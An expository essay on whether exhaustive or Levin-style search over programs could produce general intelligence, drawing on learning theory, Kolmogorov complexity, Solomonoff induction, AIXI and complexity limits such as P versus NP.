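# Can brute-force search over programs produce general intelligence? Limits from learning theory

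## The question and the concepts it needs

A computer program is a finite string of bits, so a computer can list every program, beginning with the shortest, run each in turn, and keep the first one that passes some test. This is called exhaustive, or brute-force, search. If the test really detects intelligence, and some program would pass it, the search will find such a program given enough time. Some programs never stop, so a workable search has to limit how long each one runs, and Levin search is the standard way to do this. Whoever sets up the search needs to know how to recognise intelligence, but not how it works. The difficulty is that there are about 2^l programs of length l, so each extra bit doubles the work.

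Most of what we know about avoiding that doubling comes from learning theory and cryptography. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve with limited data and computing. Cryptography depends on problems that nobody can solve quickly.

### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the question is whether one search procedure, given enough computing power, can master any learnable task, including tasks nobody has yet encountered and tasks an adversary designed to be hard. The weak form is whether a search can find one program as capable as a person across ordinary tasks, such as holding a conversation or learning a new job.

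If no fast method can learn a certain kind of rule from examples, then no fast procedure can master everything learnable, which rules out an efficient answer to the strong form. It doesn't rule out the weak form, because ordinary life may never require rules of that kind, and people may be unable to learn them either. Success in the weak form would also be little evidence for the strong form, since a program could do every office job as well as a person and still be unable to recover a cipher's secret key.

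If "given enough computing" means unlimited computing, the strong form is almost trivially true. It is more worth disputing how much computing the search needs, especially how fast that amount grows with the length of the program sought.

### Blind search and guided search

Exhaustive search tests candidates in a fixed order, regardless of earlier results. Guided search chooses the next candidate using information gathered during the search, such as a score, an earlier solution, or a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change would improve the score.

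The gap between the two can be enormous. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, a survey in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes how the mathematician Bill Cook and his colleagues found a tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no other is shorter. The number of possible tours is roughly a three followed by 211,761 zeros, but Cook's team used optimisation techniques that avoid checking them one at a time. So a vast number of candidates by itself rules out only blind search.

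Any search through programs also needs a way to choose among several that fit the data. In an example from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule 2k, which gives 10 next, and the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. Nearly everyone answers 10. Preferring the simpler rule applies Occam's razor, and trying the shortest programs first builds that preference into the search.

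### What would count as general intelligence

An everyday standard is enough for the weak form: a program is generally intelligent if it can do the range of things competent adults do about as well as they can. Psychologists have long tested people in a similar way. Alfred Binet's 1905 test consisted of 30 short tasks tied to daily life, such as counting coins and defining words, and it compared each child with others of the same age. Modern IQ scores still place a person relative to a group. Legg and Hutter object that relative scores suit machines badly, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the machines being compared keep changing. The human standard is vague in borderline cases and depends on a particular culture, but anyone can apply it by giving a program the tasks.

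Legg and Hutter wanted something that would apply to any system at all. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then make each part exact. The agent is whatever chooses the actions. The environment responds with observations and a numerical reward, and the total reward can never exceed 1. The measure takes the agent's expected total reward in every such environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, and adds these up with unequal weights. Each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves its weight. In symbols,

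Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ runs over the environments, V is the expected total reward, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ.

By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very little intelligence because it can only play chess. A basic agent that keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it learns simple patterns in many environments. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, scores highest, but no computer can run it exactly.

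The definition is precise, but the scores are less trustworthy than the formula suggests. Description lengths depend on the programming language used, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable strategy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet those that need 100 or fewer determine nearly the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

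The measure is probably best treated as one possible definition of "general" when no particular tasks are specified. It is poorly suited to checking whether a program has reached human level. It is also more lenient than the strong form of the question, since an agent can score well on the weighted total while failing in many complicated environments.

Legg and Hutter remark that solving a problem in the very long run, by trying a vast number of answers, might take hardly any intelligence. A brute-force search therefore doesn't need to be intelligent itself, but the program it finds does.

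### Existence, data and computing

Three things have to hold before a search succeeds, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The search can succeed only if a suitable program exists, which looks likely for the weak form. Legg and Hutter observe that there is no current evidence against simulating the physical universe on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Since people are part of that universe, the same applies to simulating them. We can't estimate the program's length from this argument.

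The available data also has to single out the program, or at least a set of programs that behave almost identically. This takes fewer examples than one might expect, because the number needed grows with the length of the program rather than with the number of programs of that length.

Finally, a search method has to find the program, and exhaustive search does so by testing every program on the list. The table compares the number of programs with an amount of computation that grows only as the cube of the program's length.

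| Length n, in bits | n³ | 2^n | Time to test 2^n programs at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1 million | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | about 1.1 × 10^301 | about 3 × 10^284 years |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of plain text, roughly one sentence. Faster hardware helps very little, because a machine a thousand times faster can search programs only about ten bits longer in the same time. Growth like 2^n is exponential, while growth bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n³, is polynomial. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time. The convention is crude, since it counts an impractical n^100-step algorithm as efficient, but it has proved workable.

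### P, NP and the state of the problem

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Multiplying two numbers and sorting a list of names are both in P.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP* gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a computer need only check 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. This problem is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Learning is similar in that it is easy to check that a small program or circuit fits the data but hard, as far as anyone knows, to find the smallest one that does. An algorithm for NP problems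 that was fast in practice would make that search practical.

The question of whether P equals NP was still open at the start of December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP. Even a proof that P = NP might not supply a method fast enough to use. Expectations about when an answer will come have shifted a good deal within a year. In June, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, predicted that neither humans nor machines would find a proof in its author's lifetime. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close.

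As the November result illustrates, "not polynomial" does not have to mean "exponential". The result concerns the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of an n-by-n table of numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows at least like 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. This bound grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n, which is roughly the number of operations the best known method takes, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Similarly, a proof of P ≠ NP would show that no polynomial-time method solves NP-complete problems, but by itself it would not rule out methods whose running time grows faster than any polynomial and still far more slowly than 2^n.

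### Kolmogorov complexity and one-way functions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a few lines of code can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. Leike and Hutter showed that intelligence scores lack this guarantee. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so theorists who care about efficiency use a time-bounded version, which counts only programs that finish within a given number of steps. Brute-force search can compute this version. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that the question of whether a much faster method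 exists is closely tied to the foundations of cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, even on typical inputs. Multiplication is the familiar candidate. A computer can multiply two large primes quickly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that every efficient method fails on some instances, which might be rare, whereas a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be safe. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though they are generally believed to. If they do, cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from them, and these are the tasks that threaten the strong form.

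### Learning that is probably approximately correct

The standard definition of successful learning from examples goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Servedio (2025) sets it out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. An unknown rule f labels every input 0 or 1. The learner knows a class of rules that contains f. It receives inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution unknown to it, each with its correct label, along with a small error parameter ε and a small confidence parameter δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. It must do this for every rule in the class and every distribution.

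Both allowances are necessary because the learner may draw an unrepresentative sample, which δ covers, and even a good sample can miss rare cases, which ε covers.

Suppose each input has four bits and the hidden rule is "the first bit is 1 and the third bit is 0", an AND of conditions on single bits. The learner starts with all eight possible conditions, two for each bit. It then looks only at inputs with label 1 and removes every condition that such an input violates. If the first of these inputs is 1100, the learner removes four conditions and keeps "first bit 1, second bit 1, third bit 0, fourth bit 0". If the next is 1001, it removes the conditions on the second and fourth bits, which leaves the hidden rule.

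With 20 input bits there are 3^20 such rules, about 3.5 billion. Servedio gives a general bound on the number of examples that suffice, (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)), where N is the number of rules the learner may output. For an error ε of 5 per cent and a confidence 1 − δ of 99 per cent, 532 examples are enough. With 100 input bits there are about 5 × 10^47 rules, but the bound rises only to 2,290 examples. The striking-out method handles each example once, so its running time stays small too.

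The bound on examples holds for any method that finds a rule in the class that fits all the data, so exhaustive search would need no more examples than the clever method. The bound even covers the class of all Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) of polynomial size, for which a polynomial number of examples is enough. ANDs are easy to learn because the learner can discard any condition that a positive example fails. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for circuits in general, and Servedio's survey collects strong evidence that many classes have no efficient one.

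## Predicting and acting by weighing every program

An exhaustive search that starts with the shortest programs stops at the first one that fits the data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method that instead keeps every program that fits, gives the shorter ones more weight, and uses all of them to predict what comes next. This method, Solomonoff induction, is the usual model of what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing power. AIXI extends it from predicting to acting, and has the highest score of any agent on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure.

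### Solomonoff induction

The data arrive as a string of bits, and the task is to give the probability that the next bit is a 1. Every program of l bits starts with weight 2^(−l). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes this weight as the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Theorists use languages in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight of all programs at 1 or less.

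The method runs every program and discards those whose output contradicts the data. It then sets the probability that the next bit is 1 to the share of the remaining programs' total weight that belongs to those that print a 1 next.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 repeatedly, and a 20-bit program prints the same eight bits and then a 1. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−20), so the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If no other programs fitted the data, the method would predict a 0 with probability 1,024/1,025, about 99.9 per cent. If the next bit were a 1, it would rule out the 10-bit program, and the method would then rely entirely on the 20-bit program. A full calculation includes infinitely many other programs but works in the same way.

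Some programs, such as a model of a biased coin, output probabilities instead of definite bits. Data rarely rule out such a program, so the method follows Bayes' rule and multiplies the program's weight by the probability it gave each observed bit. The starting weights are the prior, and theorists call Solomonoff's prior universal because every computable hypothesis gets some weight.

Theorists can prove a much smaller error bound for a learner that averages over all the programs than for one that follows the best program so far. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares the two, measuring error by a standard distance between the predicted and true probabilities. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the total expected error over all time is at most ln(1/w) for the weighted average of all hypotheses, and at most 21/w for a learner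 that always follows the heaviest hypothesis. For a 10-bit hypothesis, these bounds are about 7 and 21,504. The heaviest hypothesis often does much better than its bound, but in some cases its error is that large.

### The error bound

When the source involves no randomness, the proof is short. Suppose some program of s bits prints the data. That program never drops out, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2^(−s). The total starts at 1 or less, and each new bit multiplies it by the probability the method had given to that bit. The total therefore at least halves whenever the method gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, which can happen at most s times, however long the data run. On the alternating sequence above, the method makes at most ten such mistakes.

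Goldberg and colleagues give a modern proof for random sources. A randomised program of length s generates a sequence x of m blocks, x₁ to x_m. Let μ(x) be the probability that this program produces the sequence, and S(x) the probability under Solomonoff's prior. The generating program is one of those that make up the prior, so S can't be very much smaller than μ on any sequence:

S(x) ≥ 2^(−O(s)) · μ(x),

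where O(s) means at most a constant multiple of s. Taking logarithms, and averaging over the sequences that the source produces, gives

E[log(μ(x)/S(x))] ≤ O(s).

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each conditional on the blocks before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term for each prediction. The expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for the next block. This divergence measures error, since it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The errors of all m predictions therefore add up, in expectation, to at most O(s), a bound that does not depend on m.

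The last step converts divergences into differences in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, a prediction that gets the probability of some event wrong by more than ε has a divergence of at least order ε², so the expected number of such predictions is O(s/ε²). Once m is large compared with s/(ε²δ), all but a fraction δ of the predictions are within ε of the truth.

For predicting single bits, Hutter shows that the total expected squared error is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the source, plus a constant. If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, and ignoring the constant, the method should miss the true probability by more than 0.1 at most about 35,000 times. That many bits would fit in a file of about four kilobytes, so the method needs only a modest amount of data even where an exhaustive search is infeasible.

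The bound limits the total error but not its timing. If a source alternates for a million bits and then switches to another pattern, the method will assign a high probability to the wrong bit at the switch.

It also assumes that some program generates the data, which may not be true of the world. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a guarantee that avoids this assumption by comparing the method with other predictors instead of with the truth. The comparison uses log loss, which is −log p when an event occurs that the predictor gave probability p. On any sequence, a weighted average over all computable predictors does nearly as well as any one of them, because its total log loss is higher by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's starting weight. If w is 2^(−l), the difference is at most l bits.

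Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computation is ignored. That seems a fair description of the theorems, but computation is what matters most for brute-force search.

### Why no computer can run it

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. Finding the exact weight behind a string requires knowing whether programs that have printed nothing for a long time will eventually print more, and no algorithm can decide this in general. A computer can still estimate the weight, and the estimate will rise towards the true value as the computer runs more programs for longer.

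Predictions are harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such totals. Leike and Hutter showed that no computation can approach these ratios steadily from below, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Estimates of the ratios do converge, but nobody can tell how close they are, or even whether the latest is better than the one before.

A limit on running time makes the method computable. Goldberg and colleagues show that one such version runs in polynomial time, but only under an assumption that would rule out one-way functions.

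### From prediction to action

AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle it chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The programs now stand for possible environments, which read actions and print observations and rewards. AIXI discards every program that contradicts the history so far and weights each of the others by 2^(−l). It then considers every policy, meaning a complete plan for responding to whatever happens, and looks for the one that maximises

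Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q),

where p is the policy, q runs over the remaining environments, ℓ(q) is the length of q, and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in q up to some horizon. AIXI takes the action this policy recommends, receives the response, and repeats the calculation.

A small example shows how the formula balances using what the agent knows against finding out more. An agent has two levers and has only pulled the left one, which gives a reward of 0.5 each time. Two environments fit this history. In one, with a 10-bit program, the right lever gives nothing. In the other, with a 12-bit program, it always gives 1. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so a single pull of the right lever has an expected reward of 0.2, and with one pull remaining the agent should choose the left. With 100 pulls remaining, staying with the left lever yields 50. Trying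 the right lever once, and then using whichever lever is better, yields 100 with probability one fifth and 49.5 with probability four fifths, an average of 59.6. Exploring has the higher expected total whenever more than four pulls remain, so the agent explores without a separate rule telling it to.

The guarantees for AIXI are much weaker than those for prediction. AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states, but this is true more or less by construction. AIXI's predictions about the consequences of the actions it takes also converge to the truth, but there is no similar guarantee for the actions it doesn't take.

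Hutter writes, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", but does not present this as a theorem. It couldn't be a theorem in the strongest sense, because in some environments an early mistake can't be undone. For example, in one world pressing A first might bring full reward forever and pressing B first might bring none, while in another world the buttons are swapped. No agent can do well in both. Hutter does show that if some policy eventually approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, an agent that weighs the environments of that class as AIXI does will do so too. This result covers many environments in which mistakes are reversible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a further conjecture, which turned out to be false, that AIXI would almost surely converge to optimal behaviour in any computable environment.

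Hutter also cites a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment where, once the two act differently, the first policy gets full reward forever and the rival gets none. So no rival can do at least as well in every environment.

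### AIXItl

AIXI is uncomputable for the same reasons as Solomonoff induction. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A bad program could get its action chosen by overestimating its reward, so AIXItl admits only programs that it has proved never overestimate.

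AIXItl finds these proofs by brute force as well. Before its first decision, it checks whether each string of some chosen length L is a valid proof of this kind. This set-up takes time of order L² · 2^L, and each decision takes time of order t · 2^l. Levin's universal search has an exponential factor of the same kind. With l at 1,000, a single decision could require running about 10^301 programs. The set-up would normally take far longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

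The theorem shows that AIXItl's reward estimates are always at least as high as those of any program that keeps within the limits l and t and has a proof of length at most L. Hutter takes this to mean that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in time. The theorem does not fully support that conclusion, because a program might act extremely well without being able to justify a high estimate, or might never overestimate its reward but have no short proof of this. Hutter lists both as limitations. AIXItl may also switch programs halfway through a plan, which can go badly, and Hutter compares this to taking over somebody else's game of chess.

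Hutter's code-breaking example shows that a task can require little data but a great deal of computing. RSA is a widely used cipher whose public key is the product of two large primes. AIXI can learn to read RSA messages from little data, because "factor the key, then decrypt" is a very short program. That program is far too slow to be practical, but AIXI's definition doesn't count running time. AIXItl could in theory find the factors during its set-up, though Hutter says no practical amount of set-up time would be enough.

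### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can keep the universal guarantee, however slowly it runs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument, which does not rely on cryptography, in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

Every computable predictor does badly on some computable sequence. In one such sequence, each bit is whichever one has the lower probability under the predictor, based on the bits before it. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss at every step, while a program that simply prints the sequence incurs none. The program for the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor plus a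 short instruction to choose the less likely bit.

Solomonoff induction can learn all computable data only because it is itself uncomputable. Any version that runs on a computer, even with enormous time limits, fails completely on some sequence that a program slightly longer than its own can print. Legg and colleagues conclude that no implementable algorithm can learn all computable data.

One reply is to relax the requirement that a predictor be computable. Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's theory rigorous by using probabilities that a computer can approximate from below. The weighted average of all of these is itself one of them, so Putnam's argument no longer applies to the probabilities. Sterkenburg shows that it still applies to the predictions. One can feed the predictor 1s until it gives the next 1 a probability above one half, then insert a 0, and repeat. If a computer could approximate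 the predictions from below, it could recognise when to insert each 0, so the resulting sequence would be computable and would defeat the predictor. Sterkenburg adds that still weaker notions of computability don't help.

Another reply, which goes back to Solomonoff, treats the uncomputable ideal as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg finds this nearly empty, because for any computable method one can choose a programming language and a set of time limits that make it count as an approximation. Every such approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. The objection seems right about guarantees, but the ideal may still be a useful source of ideas.

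A more practical reply is that the damaging sequence is built to defeat one particular predictor. Generating it requires running that predictor at every step, so it always takes longer than predicting. There's no obvious reason why the weather, or a conversation, should work by simulating a particular learner and doing the opposite. If human predictions are computable, the argument applies to people too, yet people still predict many things well. So Putnam's argument rules out a single computable learner that succeeds on every computable sequence. This is an extreme version of the strong form of the question, and the argument has little bearing on the weak form.

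### Predictors as complex as what they learn

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no simple program can learn every reasonably simple sequence either. This holds even under a generous definition of learning, in which a predictor succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes, with no limit on the time and data it uses before then.

By Legg's theorem, a predictor that can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least about n. The proof uses Putnam's construction to build, for any predictor, a sequence that it fails to learn and that is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity can't be below n by more than that constant.

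Legg describes a predictor of nearly this minimum length. It stores one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that print an endless sequence. To make its k-th prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, then picks one that agrees with the data and predicts the symbol it printed next. Storing the number takes about n bits. No algorithm can compute it for every n, since that would solve the halting problem, so the predictor can't be short.

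For the strong form, this means there is no small universal seed. A blind search for a predictor that handles everything up to complexity n has to reach programs of about n bits, which takes about 2^n trials.

Legg also shows that, beyond a certain complexity, such predictors can't be identified mathematically. For any consistent formal system there is some m such that, for n above m, the system contains no proof that any particular predictor learns everything up to complexity n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, find such a predictor and print it, so a complex predictor would have a short description. Legg estimates m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and language, and infers that developing very general predictors must at some stage become mainly experimental.

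The best reply comes from the same paper. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program can print the n-th symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. The result also holds with any faster-growing computable function in place of 2^n. So only sequences that are extremely slow to generate require complex predictors, and it is hard to think of a practical task that would involve such a sequence.

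The short predictor, however, is an exhaustive search. After 100 symbols, it must run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or roughly 6 × 10^60 steps in all. If we consider only sequences that a computer can produce, the predictor no longer needs to be long, but its running time is still exponential.

Legg's theorem also doesn't rule out simple programs that learn to predict some complicated sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with zeros. The theorem applies only to predictors that must learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity.

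### The choice of programming language

The weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the programming language. Theorists usually regard this as harmless for prediction. Switching languages lengthens a program by at most the size of an interpreter for the old language written in the new one, so it adds at most a constant to the error bound.

The constant can be large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the error bounds on any particular sequence are finite but can be arbitrarily large, depending on the language. In Leike and Hutter's example, if a language has no programs of m bits or fewer, the theory does not guarantee fewer than m mistakes in the first m predictions. Even between ordinary languages, an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits. Thousands of extra mistakes might be tolerable for a predictor with plenty of data, but a blind search for a program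 a thousand bits longer takes 2^1000 times as long.

For AIXI, no constant limits the harm done by a bad choice of language. The earlier result, that such a choice can push AIXI's intelligence score close to the minimum, rests on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. This prior can be built around any computable policy, however foolish. A suitable language gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted average of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI will then follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some small amount ε of reward from doing so.

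Experience never corrects the mistake, because as long as AIXI obeys, the threatening environment makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary average. AIXI could test the threat only by disobeying, which it calculates isn't worth the risk. In a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could go on getting only every third bit right, although guessing by coin toss would get half right.

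Leike and Hutter construct another bad language, which makes every policy look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also gives a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define what makes a language natural. They discuss Markus Müller's attempt to rank languages by how briefly each can simulate the others, which failed because the ranking doesn't settle to a stable answer. Requiring short interpreters to and from some reference language still leaves the reference language to be chosen, and it may not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic language with ε set to one thousandth needs only about ten extra bits to run the reference language, and the interpreter in the other direction is short if the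 foolish policy is simple.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers a different defence, which covers only prediction. It measures simplicity from an "information vantage point", meaning what the learner can already access. It proves that, under this measure, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. This is a reasonable account of what makes a prior fair to a learner with a given vantage point, but someone still has to choose the vantage point.

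Defenders of Solomonoff induction can also point out that predictions made with different programming languages converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) replies that computable approximations lose this convergence. Defenders therefore can't use convergence to answer the worry about the choice of language if they also rely on an approximation to answer the worry about computability.

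AIXI's trouble comes from exploring too little, so the most useful reply is to change the agent. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can fix the problem whichever programming language is used. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores deliberately, and its average reward over time approaches the best still available from the situation it has reached. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

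When exploring, BayesExp will sometimes try actions that it calculates are very likely to be disastrous. The standard it meets is also weak, because an agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap where nothing better is possible. Short-sightedness sometimes helps. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead does succeed at predicting sequences, because threats about the future don't affect it.

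## Levin's universal search and its constant factor

Solomonoff induction and AIXI ignore running time. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search algorithm that takes it into account and can run on an ordinary computer. It works on any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, even if the user has no idea how to solve the problem. It is slower than the best possible program for the problem by at most a constant factor, but that factor is exponential in the length of the best program. Much of the later work on universal search has tried to move this factor to a less harmful part of the time bound or to shrink it by learning.

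Levin first published the search in the same short paper in which he described NP-complete problems, independently of Stephen Cook. He recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought the optimal search too abstract and cared more about the completeness result. Levin was in trouble with the Soviet authorities and hurried several papers into print while he still could, and Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the search.

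### How the search shares out its time

The user supplies a fast function g and a target x, and wants some y for which g(y) = x. In factoring, x is a large number, y is a pair of factors, and g multiplies them. In theorem proving, y is a proof and g is a program that checks it.

Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. These fractions add up to at most 1, for the same reason that Solomonoff's weights do. A program that never stops uses only its own share of the time. Whenever a program prints an answer, the search tests it with g and stops at the first answer that passes.

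To prove the bound, suppose some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check its answer. After 2^l · t steps in total, the search has run this program for t steps, so it must have finished by then.

A real computer has to run the programs one after another. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a version that works in rounds, with a time limit T that starts at 2 and doubles each round. In each round, every program of length l, up to log₂ T bits, starts from the beginning and gets T · 2^(−l) steps. When T is 16, a 1-bit program gets eight steps, a 3-bit program gets two and a 4-bit program gets one.

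Since the shares add up to at most 1, a round takes at most T steps. That round and all earlier ones together take at most 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T. The solver succeeds no later than the first round where T is at least 2^l · t. Because T doubles each round, it is less than 2 · 2^l · t in that round. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 · 2^l · t steps, not counting those spent switching between programs. Chedid's bound is 2 · 2^l · t, which assumes that the solver needs exactly the time it gets in the last round.

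How the search divides time among programs makes an enormous difference in practice but hardly any in theory. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, discusses a simpler schedule, in which the first program on a list runs at every second step, the next program takes half of the remaining steps, and so on. This slows the k-th program by a factor of about 2^k. A 40-bit program may be about the trillionth on the list, so its slowdown could be 2 to the power of a trillion. Yet Hutter points out that this schedule is also within a constant factor of optimal, because Levin search is one of the programs on the list.

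### What the factor amounts to

By the 2^l · t bound, Levin search on a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second takes about 18 minutes to find a 40-bit solver that needs a million steps. Finding a 50-bit solver with the same running time takes 13 days, a 60-bit solver 37 years, and a 100-bit solver about 4 × 10^13 years.

The constant factor does not grow with the size of the problem. If a 100-bit solver takes n³ steps on an input of n bits, Levin search takes about 2^100 · n³ steps, which is still cubic in n. If P = NP, Levin search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist. This holds even if nobody ever identifies the fast program it relies on, but the constant factor could still make the search too slow to be useful.

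Searching through programs can still be much faster than searching through answers. If the answer has 1,000 bits, trying every answer may take 2^1000 checks. If a 100-bit program finds the answer in a million steps, Levin search takes about 2^120 steps. Levin search also can't be much slower than trying every answer, because a short program can do that.

Each extra bit of program length slows the search as much as doubling the program's running time. A program ten bits longer than another therefore takes equally long to find if it runs 1,024 times faster. The Levin complexity of an answer is the smallest value of l + log₂ t, where l is the length in bits and t the running time of a program that produces it. It is a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues note in *Frontier Search* that other trade-offs between length and speed suit other purposes. Short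 programs deserve more weight when the goal is the shortest possible description of some data, and fast ones when the program will run every day.

Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so Levin infers that they have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Such guessing would need a very economical internal language, since every wasted bit doubles the search. Levin suspects that we have one, because people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but calls this "just a feeling". The formal version of the question, which remains open, is whether every algorithm for a problem such as three-colouring a network can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether there is a perfect algorithm that can't.

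Mathematicians show that good general problem-solvers exist. They are weaker evidence about blind search, because they start with an education and other people's theorems, which leave them much less to find.

### A matching lower bound

Levin's result gives an upper bound on search time. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves a lower bound for searches that learn about a candidate only from its score, meaning how much of a target sequence it reproduces. Such searches include Levin search and evolutionary methods that mutate programs and keep the better ones.

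Silva treats a program as a form with blank fields, such as which operation to perform or which memory register to read. The "coupling width" is the largest number of fields that must all change together before the score changes. If κ fields are coupled in this way, each has d possible values, and only one combination improves the score, then a search may have to score on the order of (d − 1)^κ candidates. With eight possible registers for each of ten coupled fields, this is about 280 million. The search can't use the score to choose which candidates to try next, because the score stays the same until all κ fields change at once.

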